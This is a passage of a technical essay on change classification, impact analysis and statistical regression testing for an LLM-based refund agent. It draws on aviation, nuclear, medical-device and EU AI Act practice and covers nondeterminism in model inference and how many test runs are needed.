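R4 has to stay partly in the prompt, because no simple rule can decide whether a customer is describing a faulty kettle or a misused one. Code can still enforce an outer limit, such as no refunds on orders more than a year old. For rules that depend on what people said, *PolicyGuard* (2026) puts a second model between the agent and its tools to check, for example, that the agent verified the customer's identity before a refund. This may catch many errors, but the checker is also stochastic and needs its own requirements and tests.

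Moving rules into code also shortens the prompt, which makes the model more likely to follow the rules that remain. If a model followed each of forty instructions in 99% of conversations, independently of the others, it would follow all forty in only about 67% (0.99^40). In practice, the rate for each instruction also tends to fall as more are added. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 kept to a limit on characters per line 99% and 97% of the time when that was the only instruction, but 20% and 2% of the time when there were five others.

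Those models are long out of date, but later work has also found a decline with longer lists. Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules about words to include. According to the summary in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models held steady up to a certain number of rules and then declined more sharply. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that accuracy also fell over the course of a conversation, by more than 11% between the first and last turns with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to 90–100%.

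Much of this research uses artificial rules that a program can check, and a refund prompt of twenty sentences has far fewer than 500 rules. The results are a reason to expect some decline, but they don't show how large it would be for the shop's own agent. The shop can measure that by running the R4 conversations twice, once with the refund request in the first message and once with it after a dozen turns about something else.

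### Where the chain breaks

An engineer can trace R4 through the table from the need to the requirement and then to a sentence in the prompt. In an aircraft program, the next link would lead to the code that implements the requirement. In the agent, the requirement is implemented by the model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, and nobody can say which weights implement the returns policy.

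Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give three reasons. A network has millions of weights, and different subsets matter for different inputs, so an engineer cannot trace the effect of any one weight. The weights come from example data and not from requirements, so a trace would have to pass through the data. The network also builds intermediate representations that people cannot interpret. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, had already found that part of the problem begins with the requirements, because developers turn to neural networks for tasks whose requirements they typically cannot break down into low-level ones. Recognising a faulty kettle is such a task. If the shop could write low-level requirements for it, the shop could program them and would not need a model.

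EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autopilot software, studied the problem in two projects called *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, or CoDANN. The first project's 2020 report began to define learning assurance, a concept from EASA's AI roadmap. The report's "W-shaped" process keeps the ordinary requirements work at the start and ordinary verification at the end. In between, the developer manages the training data, plans and runs the training, tests the trained model on data not used in training, and tests it again on the hardware that will run it in flight. An independent check covers the data and the training.

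In the second report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write that the weights of a deep network have no straightforward meaning, and that working out how they generally lead to a decision is beyond a human mind. Instead of relying on that understanding, they base trust in the system on data that a pilot can inspect, a documented training process, and a statistical argument that performance on the test data will carry over to real flights.

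The same report describes how Daedalean's aircraft detector identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images had included a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a part shaped much like a cone. No requirement called for detecting cones, so in an ordinary program the code behind this behaviour would count as extraneous and an engineer would remove it. The detector is a network, so there is no such line of code to remove. The developers can find such behaviour only by testing and inspecting the model's outputs, and will probably have to correct it through the training data.

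Because requirements can't be traced to a model's weights, a requirement on a learned part needs a permitted failure rate. In the illustrative hazard table of Durand and colleagues, a system may fail to detect the runway on at most one approach in 10,000. They also propose that a separate quality team keep the final test data hidden from the developers, so that the developers can't tune the model to the test. The shop can copy both ideas. It can write "at most one conversation in 200" beside R4, although showing with any confidence that the agent meets this limit takes many test runs. It can also keep some test conversations hidden from whoever edits the prompt.

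The shop cannot use most of the rest of the European approach, because it depends on access to the training data and on a fixed model that always gives the same output for the same input. The shop therefore has to rely almost entirely on its tests. This works only if the test conversations resemble real customer conversations, an assumption that Cima and colleagues call crucial even for developers with full access.

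### Completeness rules for the prompt itself

One response is to stop trying to trace the model and to be stricter about the text that governs it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, June 2026) argues that aviation's rules fail for AI systems but can still apply to their governing documents, meaning system prompts, policies and AGENTS.md files (instructions for coding agents kept within a software project). Even if the model is stochastic, the document is fixed text that a reviewer can check before deployment.

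Zietsman takes three requirements from aviation. Each claim in the document should link to a check, and each check to a claim. The document should state when it stops being valid, an idea he adapts from DO-330's rules on when a software tool must be requalified. It should also define in advance what evidence will count. His best argument is that nothing forces anyone to notice vague wording in a prompt. A programmer who receives a vague requirement may find that she cannot write code from it and ask what it means, but a model given a vague prompt will produce something anyway.

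Zietsman also says that 37% of AI governance documents fall below a quality threshold. The figure comes from his companion study, *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (2026), and the evidence for it is limited. He collected 34 AGENTS.md files from public projects on GitHub. Three AI models scored each file from 0 to 5, with up to one point for each of five features: a definition of success, criteria for judging the output, limits on scope, rules for handling different kinds of data, and a check before anybody accepts the result.

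The 37% is the share of scores below the threshold (38 of 102), not the share of documents. Two of the models put 50% and 47% of the files below it, and the third put only 15%, so the result depends largely on which model does the scoring. No person scored the files for comparison. The threshold is 3.0 in the method description but 2.5 in the results. The top-scoring file was the author's own, which Zietsman discloses. The files instruct coding agents in public projects, so they provide little evidence about customer-service prompts inside companies.

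In the later paper, Zietsman added two features, after which 32 of the 34 files fell below a new threshold of 3.5 out of 7. All the files scored zero for stating when they expire, and the five AI raters agreed on this, so it seems a more reliable result than the totals. A reader can check whether a file includes such a statement without judging the file's quality, and the shop could easily add one: "Valid for the model snapshot of 15 September 2026, a refund limit of $200 and policy set v31."

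The main objection to the scores is that Zietsman designed the framework, set the threshold and then found that most documents fall short of it. He acknowledges the circularity and says that calibrating the thresholds would need data linking document scores to actual failures. Such data may be slow to arrive, since requirements accounted for the smallest share of contributions, and testing for the largest, in the 355 papers that Ge, Feng and colleagues reviewed in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026). The features also measure only whether something is present, so a prompt with a clearly stated but wrong refund limit would earn full marks for scope.

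A model may also fail to follow a complete prompt. Zietsman concedes this and claims only that people can tell when to review a document if it states its limits. That is useful, but it does not help with R3, for which the shop needs code.

His proposal could even make compliance worse if deployers put its definitions, criteria and expiry dates in the prompt, because models follow long lists of instructions less reliably than short ones. The shop can avoid this by keeping the reasons, tests and expiry conditions in the trace table, where reviewers need them, and giving the model only the instructions it has to act on.

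## Classifying a change and working out what it touches

Before an organisation changes an aircraft, a medical device or a nuclear plant, it has to work out what the change could affect, a task engineers call change impact analysis. It then applies classification rules to the result to determine whether it can approve the change itself or needs a regulator's agreement. Most deployers have no regulator to ask about their agents, but they still have to decide who must approve a change, such as whether a new prompt needs only a colleague's review or finance's agreement too.

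### Eight criteria for a nuclear plant

The owner of an American nuclear plant keeps a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses the accidents it must withstand. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* lets the owner make a change without the NRC's prior approval only if the change requires no amendment to the technical specifications in the licence and meets none of eight criteria. The table paraphrases the criteria and adds a version of each for the refund agent.

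| The owner needs prior approval if the change would: | Comparable question for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent | Will wrong refunds become more common? |
| Make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely | Will the refund limit or daily cap fail more often? |
| Make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse | Will a wrong refund cost more? |
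| Make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse | If a safeguard fails, will the shop lose more? |
| Make a new type of accident possible | Could the agent cause a harm that nobody has assessed, such as cancelling an order? |
| Make possible a malfunction with a new result | Could a familiar fault, such as a failed policy search, now end differently? |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material | Does the change alter a hard limit? |
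| Depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis | Does the change alter how the shop tests or marks the agent? |

The last criterion concerns the safety analysis rather than the plant. An owner could make the same plant appear safer by switching to a more lenient method of calculation. The rule therefore requires NRC approval for a new method unless its results are conservative or essentially the same as before, or the NRC has already approved the method for that use. Replacing the model that grades an AI agent raises the same problem, because a more lenient grader could give an unchanged agent higher scores.

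The phrase "more than minimal" came from a 1999 revision. Until then, a change needed approval if it involved an "unreviewed safety question", which could include a very small increase in risk. An NRC staff paper (1999) describes proposals to drop the term and allow minimal increases. Change control for agents needs a similar allowance because no finite number of tests can show that a new prompt has left the failure rate unchanged.

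The rule also covers written procedures. One plant needed a door closed to maintain the pressure boundary of its control room, and it replaced automatic closing with instructions for staff to close the door. In an inspection report, the NRC recorded a violation because the plant's evaluation was inadequate and it had not obtained prior approval, although the safety significance was very low. The shop would be making a similar change if it removed the $200 check from the refund tool and wrote "never refund more than $200" in the prompt.

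An owner who decides that a change needs no approval must write down why. The owner also sends the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years, and keeps the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. For the shop, it would be enough to write a paragraph beside each change giving the reason for its classification, so that somebody can check it later.

### Aircraft and medical devices

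The FAA's regulations divide changes to an aircraft design into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. An applicant can get a minor change approved by a method agreed with the FAA without first submitting supporting data, but must submit data for a major one.

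For software, most of that definition is of little help, so the FAA's Order 8110.49 (2003) lists what an impact analysis should cover. It includes:

- traceability, to find the affected requirements, code and tests;
- spare memory and spare processing time;
- the flow of data and control through the program, and its inputs and outputs;
- the development tools and processes;
- operational characteristics, such as limits and what the crew sees;
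- maintenance tasks on which the certification depends;
- partitioning, meaning the separation that stops a fault in one part from reaching another.

Most of this applies to an agent too. For example, a model accepts a limited amount of text, so a longer system prompt leaves less room for the conversation, much as a larger program leaves less free memory. Under the partitioning item, the shop would check whether a new tool gives the agent another way to pay out money that bypasses the refund tool's limit.

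In American medical device law, a 510(k) is the notification by which a maker shows the FDA that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes to existing devices helps the maker decide when a change needs a new one. If the only purpose is to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, the maker documents the change and goes ahead. The same applies if the change only returns the device to its cleared specification. Otherwise the maker considers whether the change:

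- creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not effectively control;
- requires a new or altered safeguard against such harm;
- could significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the device's intended use.

A yes to any of these questions generally means the maker needs a new 510(k). The maker answers them before testing, but should reconsider the answers if the tests give unexpected results. Deployers should adopt that rule in particular, because people are poor at predicting how a model will react to a few new words. They should treat a prompt change's class as provisional until the tests are finished.

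The FDA and NRC compare changes with different baselines. The FDA compares the modified device with the most recently cleared version, so the effects of several small changes count together. Section 50.59 instead treats the safety report as already including earlier changes that the owner evaluated. If the shop compared each version of its agent only with the one before, ten changes that each added 0.1 percentage points to the rate of wrong refunds could all pass as minimal. Together they would raise the rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, or from 50 wrong refunds a month to 150. The shop should therefore also compare every new version with a fixed, older baseline.

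### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, before such a system goes on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a later change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed.

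The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if its maker determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exception resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

A deployer can also take on the maker's legal duties by substantially modifying someone else's high-risk system. EU medical device law is similar. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter from a society for regulatory professionals, describes an AI that reads laboratory test curves from plant, animal and human samples. If a hospital trains it further to read tests for the COVID-19 virus, the hospital is making a more specific claim, which requires better performance. This is a significant change, and the hospital takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities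 for it.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A deployer with a high-risk system can find the current date in the latest consolidated text of the Act, since many guides still give the original timetable. The refund agent is unlikely to be affected, because the Act does not list answering refund requests as a high-risk use.

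### Who has to show that a change is harmless

DO-330 is aviation's standard for qualifying software tools, such as test programs, so that engineers can rely on their output. Zietsman, drawing on a published guide to the standard, distinguishes three cases in which a developer wants to reuse a qualified tool. If the tool, its requirements, its records and its operating environment are unchanged, the developer can reuse it. If only the environment has changed, the developer must first show that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply. If the tool itself has changed, the developer must requalify it, but an impact analysis can limit the work to the affected parts.

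Whatever the size of the change, the developer has to consider whether it affects the relationship between the tool's output and the certification objectives that depend on it. The old qualification does not carry over to a new environment unless the developer shows that it still applies.

The refund agent's grading model fits these cases well. The shop can keep using the same snapshot, settings and instructions to mark the same kind of conversation. If the shop begins to serve customers in Spanish, the unchanged grading model is working in a new environment, and the quality team has to show that the model's marks on Spanish conversations agree with human marks. If the snapshot changes, the team must check the grading model again.

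DO-330's rule about proof is also useful for changes to the agent itself. Under this approach, anyone who wants to skip the tests after a small prompt change has to show that they are unnecessary, whereas in most offices the person who objects to the change has to explain what could go wrong.

### Impact propagation

All these rules assume that somebody knows what a change can affect. The usual method is to follow the recorded dependencies with a simple algorithm, called impact propagation:

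1. Mark the changed item.
2. Mark every item that depends directly on a marked item.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

Suppose the shop changes its policy documents. The first round marks the retrieval index built from them, the second marks the policy search, and the third marks the agent, which uses the search results. The next rounds mark the requirements that rely on the agent's answers and the tests for those requirements. Someone who looked only at direct dependencies would have rebuilt the index and checked nothing else.

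Let M₀ contain only the changed item, and let each later set Mₖ₊₁ contain everything in Mₖ plus every item that depends directly on something in Mₖ. The process ends when Mₖ₊₁ = Mₖ, which must happen because it never removes an item and the number of items is finite. The result, called a least fixed point, is the smallest set that includes the changed item and everything that depends on any member of the set.

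ACM, Quessada-Vial's configuration model for agents, formalises the same idea. The changed item gets the state "local", the items that the change reaches get "propagated", and the rest keep "none". An item marked "propagated" needs to be evaluated again but has not necessarily failed. Each link between items has a policy. A "blocking" link passes the impact on and may make the dependent item ineligible for use until someone reassesses it. A "warning" link passes on an alert without directly determining eligibility. The other two policies, "informational" and "none", pass nothing on.

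In Quessada-Vial's eleven-item test configuration, a local change affected two items and a change of model affected five. In a separate thirteen-item configuration, built to contain indirect dependencies, checking only direct links found six of the nine affected items, while ACM found all nine. The paper also reports that ACM reduced the number of elements to inspect by between 61.5% and 84.6%, but this figure does not measure time saved. The experiment did not measure whether items marked as affected behaved differently after the change.

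### Why the method over-reports for a model or prompt

Propagation works well for ordinary code because each part of a program usually has a limited number of dependents. If an engineer changes how the refund tool adds up earlier refunds on an order, the links lead to R1 (the limit on refunds per order) and its tests. The email tool is not affected. This holds as long as the refund tool's description and the text it returns to the model stay the same, because both are part of the model's input.

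The model and the system prompt contribute to everything the agent writes and every tool request it makes. If the shop has 300 test conversations, a new model marks all 300 as possibly affected, and so does a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt. The marks are correct, but they don't help anyone decide where to look first. ACM's policies can't separate a corrected typo from a completely new tone either, because ACM sets the policy by type of link, and both edits travel along the same link from prompt to agent.

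A tempting remedy is to guess which conversations a sentence concerns and test only those. This is unsafe, since an instruction to sound more sympathetic contains nothing about refunds but could still make the agent more willing to pay them. The shop has better options:

- It can move rules into code, as with R3, the rule on who may receive order details. This removes them from the model's list of dependents.
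- It can test everything but vary the effort, with more repetitions for larger changes and for more harmful failures.
- It can run the old and new versions on the same conversations and read the ones in which they take different actions.

The last option is to measure the impact of a change instead of reasoning about it. This is probably the best impact analysis available for a component that nobody can trace internally, though random variation in the answers makes them harder to compare.

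### Hatch: a dependency that the engineer did not know about

Propagation can also miss effects of a change, because it follows only recorded links. On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically from full power and stayed down for 48 hours. According to *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, a Washington Post report (Krebs, 2008), an engineer had installed a software update on one computer on the plant's business network.

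The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronise the data on the two systems. In *Software Update Shuts Down Nuclear Power Plant*, Garabito quotes the Post's account of what followed, which cites a report filed with the NRC. When the updated computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system, and the safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in the reservoirs of cooling water. Krebs reports that the engineer did not know restarting the business computer would reset the control system.

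The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) confirms the shutdown but describes an actual loss of feedwater, the water that the plant pumps into the reactor. The water level fell to about 60 inches below the gauge's zero point, while the top of the fuel was about 150 inches below it. Emergency pumps started automatically and restored the level. The two accounts are compatible if the reset first interrupted the feedwater, but the notification was filed the same afternoon, when the cause was still under investigation. The software explanation therefore rests on the Post's account of the later report.

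An impact analysis for the update would have started with a business computer, which seems far from a reactor. The two systems were linked, but the person making the change did not have that information at hand. Shared infrastructure can link parts of a plant even when no data passes between them. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes an earlier case at the Browns Ferry plant, where excessive traffic on an Ethernet network caused microprocessor-controlled equipment to fail. Operators had to shut down Unit 3 manually.

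The refund agent has similar links outside its manifest. Someone may copy text into the policy documents from product pages that the marketing team edits. Another program may share the agent's account with the model's provider and use up the allowance on a busy day, causing the agent to fail. To find these links, the shop has to ask the people who run neighbouring systems, and it should record any that an incident reveals. It can also treat missing data as a fault. At Hatch, a missing reading triggered the same response as a low one. If the order look-up returns nothing, the agent's code should not assume that the order has had no earlier refunds.

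### The 737 MAX: a limit that outgrew its safety assessment

Engineers on the Boeing 737 MAX knew that its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had changed, but they did not update everything that depended on the old design. MCAS is flight-control software that can push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and limited it to moving the stabiliser 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

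According to a 2020 timeline of the certification by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of it, but key certification engineers said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in 2019 that the documents submitted for certification had not been kept up to date with the changes to MCAS and contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

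MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but had not simulated a sensor fault causing it. The test pilots therefore did not face the other alarms that such a fault would set off at the same time.

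The crashes had several causes, and a properly updated assessment might not have prevented them by itself. But the limit was an input to judgements about how severe a failure would be, how pilots would respond and how much scrutiny the FAA needed to apply. An impact analysis confined to the software would have missed all three. The dependency record therefore also has to include the hazard assessment and its assumptions, with a link to them from each number they use.

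For the refund agent, several judgements depend on the $200 limit. If it rises to $500, the 50 wrong refunds a month that the shop was prepared to tolerate could cost up to $25,000 instead of $10,000. Without the daily cap, the worst day would now fall in the high level, so the cap's code needs the testing required for that level before the limit changes. The agent would also begin to handle refunds between $200 and $500, which staff handled before, and perhaps none of its test conversations involve a purchase of that size. MCAS similarly began to operate in conditions outside its original design.

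### Five changes to the refund agent

The shop needs only two classes of change. A change is minor if it leaves every requirement, limit, permission and safeguard unchanged and is not meant to alter what the agent does. Anything else is major, as is any change to a component that the shop cannot inspect. Both classes go through change control. The person who proposes a change also proposes its class, and a second person has to agree. The table describes the shop after it has enforced R3 in code and written the missing test for R5. The requirements that still depend on the model are then R4 (the returns policy) and R5 (what to do when a tool fails).

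| Change | Class | Tests triggered | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in the prompt | Minor, if the meaning is the same | All test conversations, with few repetitions | A second person in customer service |
| New tone | Major | All test conversations, plus insistent customers who do not qualify for a refund | Head of customer service, after quality has reviewed the results |
| Refund limit raised from $200 to $500 | Major | Refunds of $500.00 and $500.01; a second refund that takes an order over $500; the daily cap; new conversations about purchases of $200 to $500 | Head of finance, after reassessing the worst day |
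| New model snapshot | Major | Everything, with the most repetitions for R4 and R5 | Heads of quality and customer service |
| Refreshed policy documents | Minor if no rule changes, otherwise major | Fixed search questions; all R4 conversations, with expected results checked against the new text; a sample of the rest | A second person in customer service; finance too if a refund rule changes |

Correcting a typo can be a major change. If the prompt contains "refunds are now available on gift cards" where somebody meant "not available", changing one letter reverses the policy, and the shop should also look for refunds the agent has already paid because of the mistake. Fixing a misspelt "receive" leaves the policy as it was, but the shop should still run the conversations, because this takes little effort and nobody can show by reading the prompt that the model will treat both spellings alike.

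The change of tone is the one most teams would probably misclassify. It alters no rule and may come from a marketing department that sees it as a matter of style. But it is meant to alter every reply, and a more apologetic agent may concede more. If the results for R4 hold up, approval should take a few minutes.

Refreshing documents can change the correct answers as well as the agent's behaviour. If the returns period goes from 30 days to 60, an existing test that expects the agent to refuse a return on a 31-day-old order will fail even though the agent is right. Someone has to update the expected result, and it should not be the person who changed the policy document, because the same misreading could then end up in both.

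### Two dimensions instead of one

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers a more detailed scheme in *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements*. The scheme classifies each change by technical scope, such as a prompt update, tool change, model change or architecture change, and by business impact, which ranges from none through minor adjustment and significant process change to compliance-affecting. The combination determines which approvals and documentation the change needs and how rigorous the testing must be. AWS leaves the deployer to fill in the resulting matrix.

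The second dimension helps most with the refund limit. In a purely technical review, the change is one edited number, but a business review would show that the agent can now pay out two and a half times as much per order. The nuclear criteria and the shop's two classes give the same result because they are based only on consequences. AWS's technical dimension also helps a deployer choose which tests to run and which specialists to involve. Refreshed policy documents have no obvious place among its examples of technical scope, so a deployer that uses the scheme should add a category for data.

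AWS's example of a quick approval is a prompt wording tweak with no business impact. But someone rates the impact before the tests are run, and testing is the main way to find out what impact a prompt change has. The scheme would be safer if it added DO-330's burden of proof, so that the proposer had to support a rating of "none" with test results.

AWS also warns that if the process is too burdensome, teams will bypass it for urgent changes and create an informal one with no records. This is a serious risk for the shop, since customer service staff can see a bad answer within minutes and will want to correct the prompt at once. Automated tests that finish in half an hour would do more to keep them within the process than a stricter rule. AWS recommends tracking how long approvals take, and a deployer could compare those times with the number of edits made outside the process that its hash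 checks catch.

The older classification rules begin when somebody proposes a change to the system, but an agent can also become wrong because the business around it changes. If the shop starts accepting returns at a new warehouse, the agent will keep sending customers to the old address until somebody updates its documents. AWS suggests listing which agents depend on which business processes, notifying the agents' owners when a process changes, and checking periodically, for example every quarter, that the agents still match the processes. The shop would add the warehouse procedure to its dependency record and link it to the policy documents, so that a change by the logistics team also marks the agent as affected.

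## Re-testing a component that can answer differently each time

After changing an ordinary program, engineers rerun the tests that the change could affect. If a test passes, they count the requirement as met until the next change. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind this practice that don't hold for a stochastic agent: the same input always gives the same output, and a test either passes or fails.

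The old rule still works for the refund tool, the daily cap and the rest of the agent's deterministic code, and it can also work for code that handles the model's output. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records what the model and tools returned during a real run, then replays part of the recording while new code runs live. The replayed responses never vary, so an engineer can turn an incident into an ordinary regression test. On six recorded failures with simulated model responses, the tests always failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. However, a replay cannot test a new prompt or model, because the recorded responses came from the old one.

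For the model itself, one passing run is weak evidence. If the agent wrongly refunds a certain 31-day-old kettle in one run out of five, a single test of that case will pass 80% of the time. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and suggests this may be a sign of unannounced changes by the provider. With so few runs, ordinary variation would explain the result equally well.

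The shop also has to define a pass without requiring identically worded replies. It can check what the agent did, such as whether it paid a refund, how much and on which order. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests testing relations between runs as well. For example, two wordings of the same request should lead to the same refund.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A model's answers can still vary when its temperature is set to zero to remove randomness. At that setting, the software always picks the token (a short piece of text) that the model gives the most weight, so the answer should never change. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an open model gave 80 different answers to one request sent 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as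 "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from many customers in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. When two candidate tokens have almost equal weights, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ. The refund agent's reply can therefore depend on how busy the provider's server is.

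Answers can also differ because of caching, in which a server reuses work it did for earlier text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found this effect in requests sent one at a time rather than in batches. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

Some providers let customers set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a seed controls the sampling but not the rounding. Cohere, a model provider, warns that updates to its models may invalidate a seed. A deployer that runs its own model can get more repeatable answers by modifying the arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers this way. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode in its serving software.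 The shop rents its model, so it generally cannot choose how the provider's server does the arithmetic.

Perfect repeatability would help the shop reproduce a fault, but the shop would still need to test the agent on a sample of the conversations it will handle to estimate how often it fails. A customer might write "the kettle's broken" instead of "my kettle is faulty", and the agent could handle one correctly and the other wrongly even if its answer to each never changed.

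### How many clean runs

If an agent's failure rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When all *n* runs do succeed, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%, the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

With one clean run, the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. With 300 clean runs it is about 1%, and lowering it to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. By the same arithmetic, nobody could run enough tests to show that an aircraft system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

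For R4, the returns-policy rule with its limit of one failure in 200 conversations, the shop needs about 600 runs without a failure. Even an agent that fails once in 1,000 conversations, a fifth of the allowed rate, has only a 55% chance of passing (0.999⁶⁰⁰). The shop can instead allow one failure in about 950 runs, which gives the same bound, but it has to choose between the two plans before it sees any results.

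The runs must also cover different conversations, like those customers really have. If the shop runs one conversation 600 times, it learns very little about the others.

### Comparing the old version with the new one

Suppose the agent handles 95% of test conversations correctly. Most of its failures are harmless, such as passing an easy request to a person. The shop worries that a new prompt will lower the rate to 92%, which would mean 300 more failed conversations a month.

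A test for such a fall can go wrong in two ways. It may report a difference when there is none, and the usual two-sided 5% level limits the chance of this to 5%. It may also miss a real fall. A test with 80% power detects the fall four times out of five. If the shop tries each version on its own set of conversations, the number it needs for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.03² ≈ 1,060.

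The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power, respectively. The last term is the square of the difference, so detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many conversations. Bhardwaj estimates that about 100 runs per scenario are needed to detect a fall of 10 points, which would be a disaster in a customer-service agent.

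The shop can save work by running both versions on the same conversations. It then uses McNemar's test, which counts only the conversations on which the versions disagree. If neither version is better, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and about half should favour each. Suppose 4% of conversations get worse and 1% get better, so the versions disagree on 5%. The number of conversations needed is now

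*n* = (1.96 × √0.05 + 0.84 × √(0.05 − 0.03²))² / 0.03² ≈ 430.

In 430 conversations, the shop would expect about 17 to get worse and four to get better. Tossing a fair coin 21 times would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the two designs on 40 pairs of models and found that pairing reduced the number of cases needed by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Pairing helps because the same conversations tend to be hard for both versions. If every conversation had the same chance of failing, the versions would disagree on about 12% of them by chance, and the paired test would again need about 1,060 conversations. The shop can estimate how much pairing would help by running the current version twice on the same conversations and counting how often the results differ.

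### Repeated runs of the same conversation

Running each of the shop's 300 test conversations ten times gives less information than running 3,000 separate conversations, because runs of the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between those runs is ρ, then *k* runs of each of *m* conversations estimate the average success rate as precisely as *mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) separate conversations.

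In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions ten times each on four small open models and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.96. At those values, the shop's 3,000 results would be worth only 310 to 390 separate conversations. Long conversations with tools probably vary more from run to run than exam answers do, so the agent's correlation may be lower. The shop will still gain more from writing new conversations than from repeating old ones. When it repeats them, it should average the runs of each conversation and then compare the averages. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops formal tests for data grouped this way.

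Repeating a test is the right way to measure consistency. An agent with a 95% chance of success in every conversation will succeed eight times in a row only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). But an agent could also average 95% by always failing on one kind of request that makes up 5% of the total and always succeeding on the rest. The second agent is easier to manage because the code can send that kind of request to a person.

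In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, including refunds, with 20 runs per task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of single runs and completed 47.53% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded 20 times on almost none of them (0.665²⁰ is about 0.03%). Instead, it did nearly half the tasks dependably, and its failures were concentrated in the rest. Kimi-K3 was not far behind on single runs, at 57.37%, but completed only 17.60% of tasks every time, so comparing the averages alone would hide most of the difference between the two models.

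Developers sometimes report instead the share of tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in several attempts. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of tasks and every time on 10.93%. The higher figure is of no use to the shop, which cannot try again after paying the wrong customer.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score consistency separately. For a task with success rate *p*, the score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A success rate of 95% gives a score of 0.81. Using this and other measures, they tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. A newer model with higher average accuracy may therefore be no more reliable than the one it replaces.

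### Showing that a change is no worse

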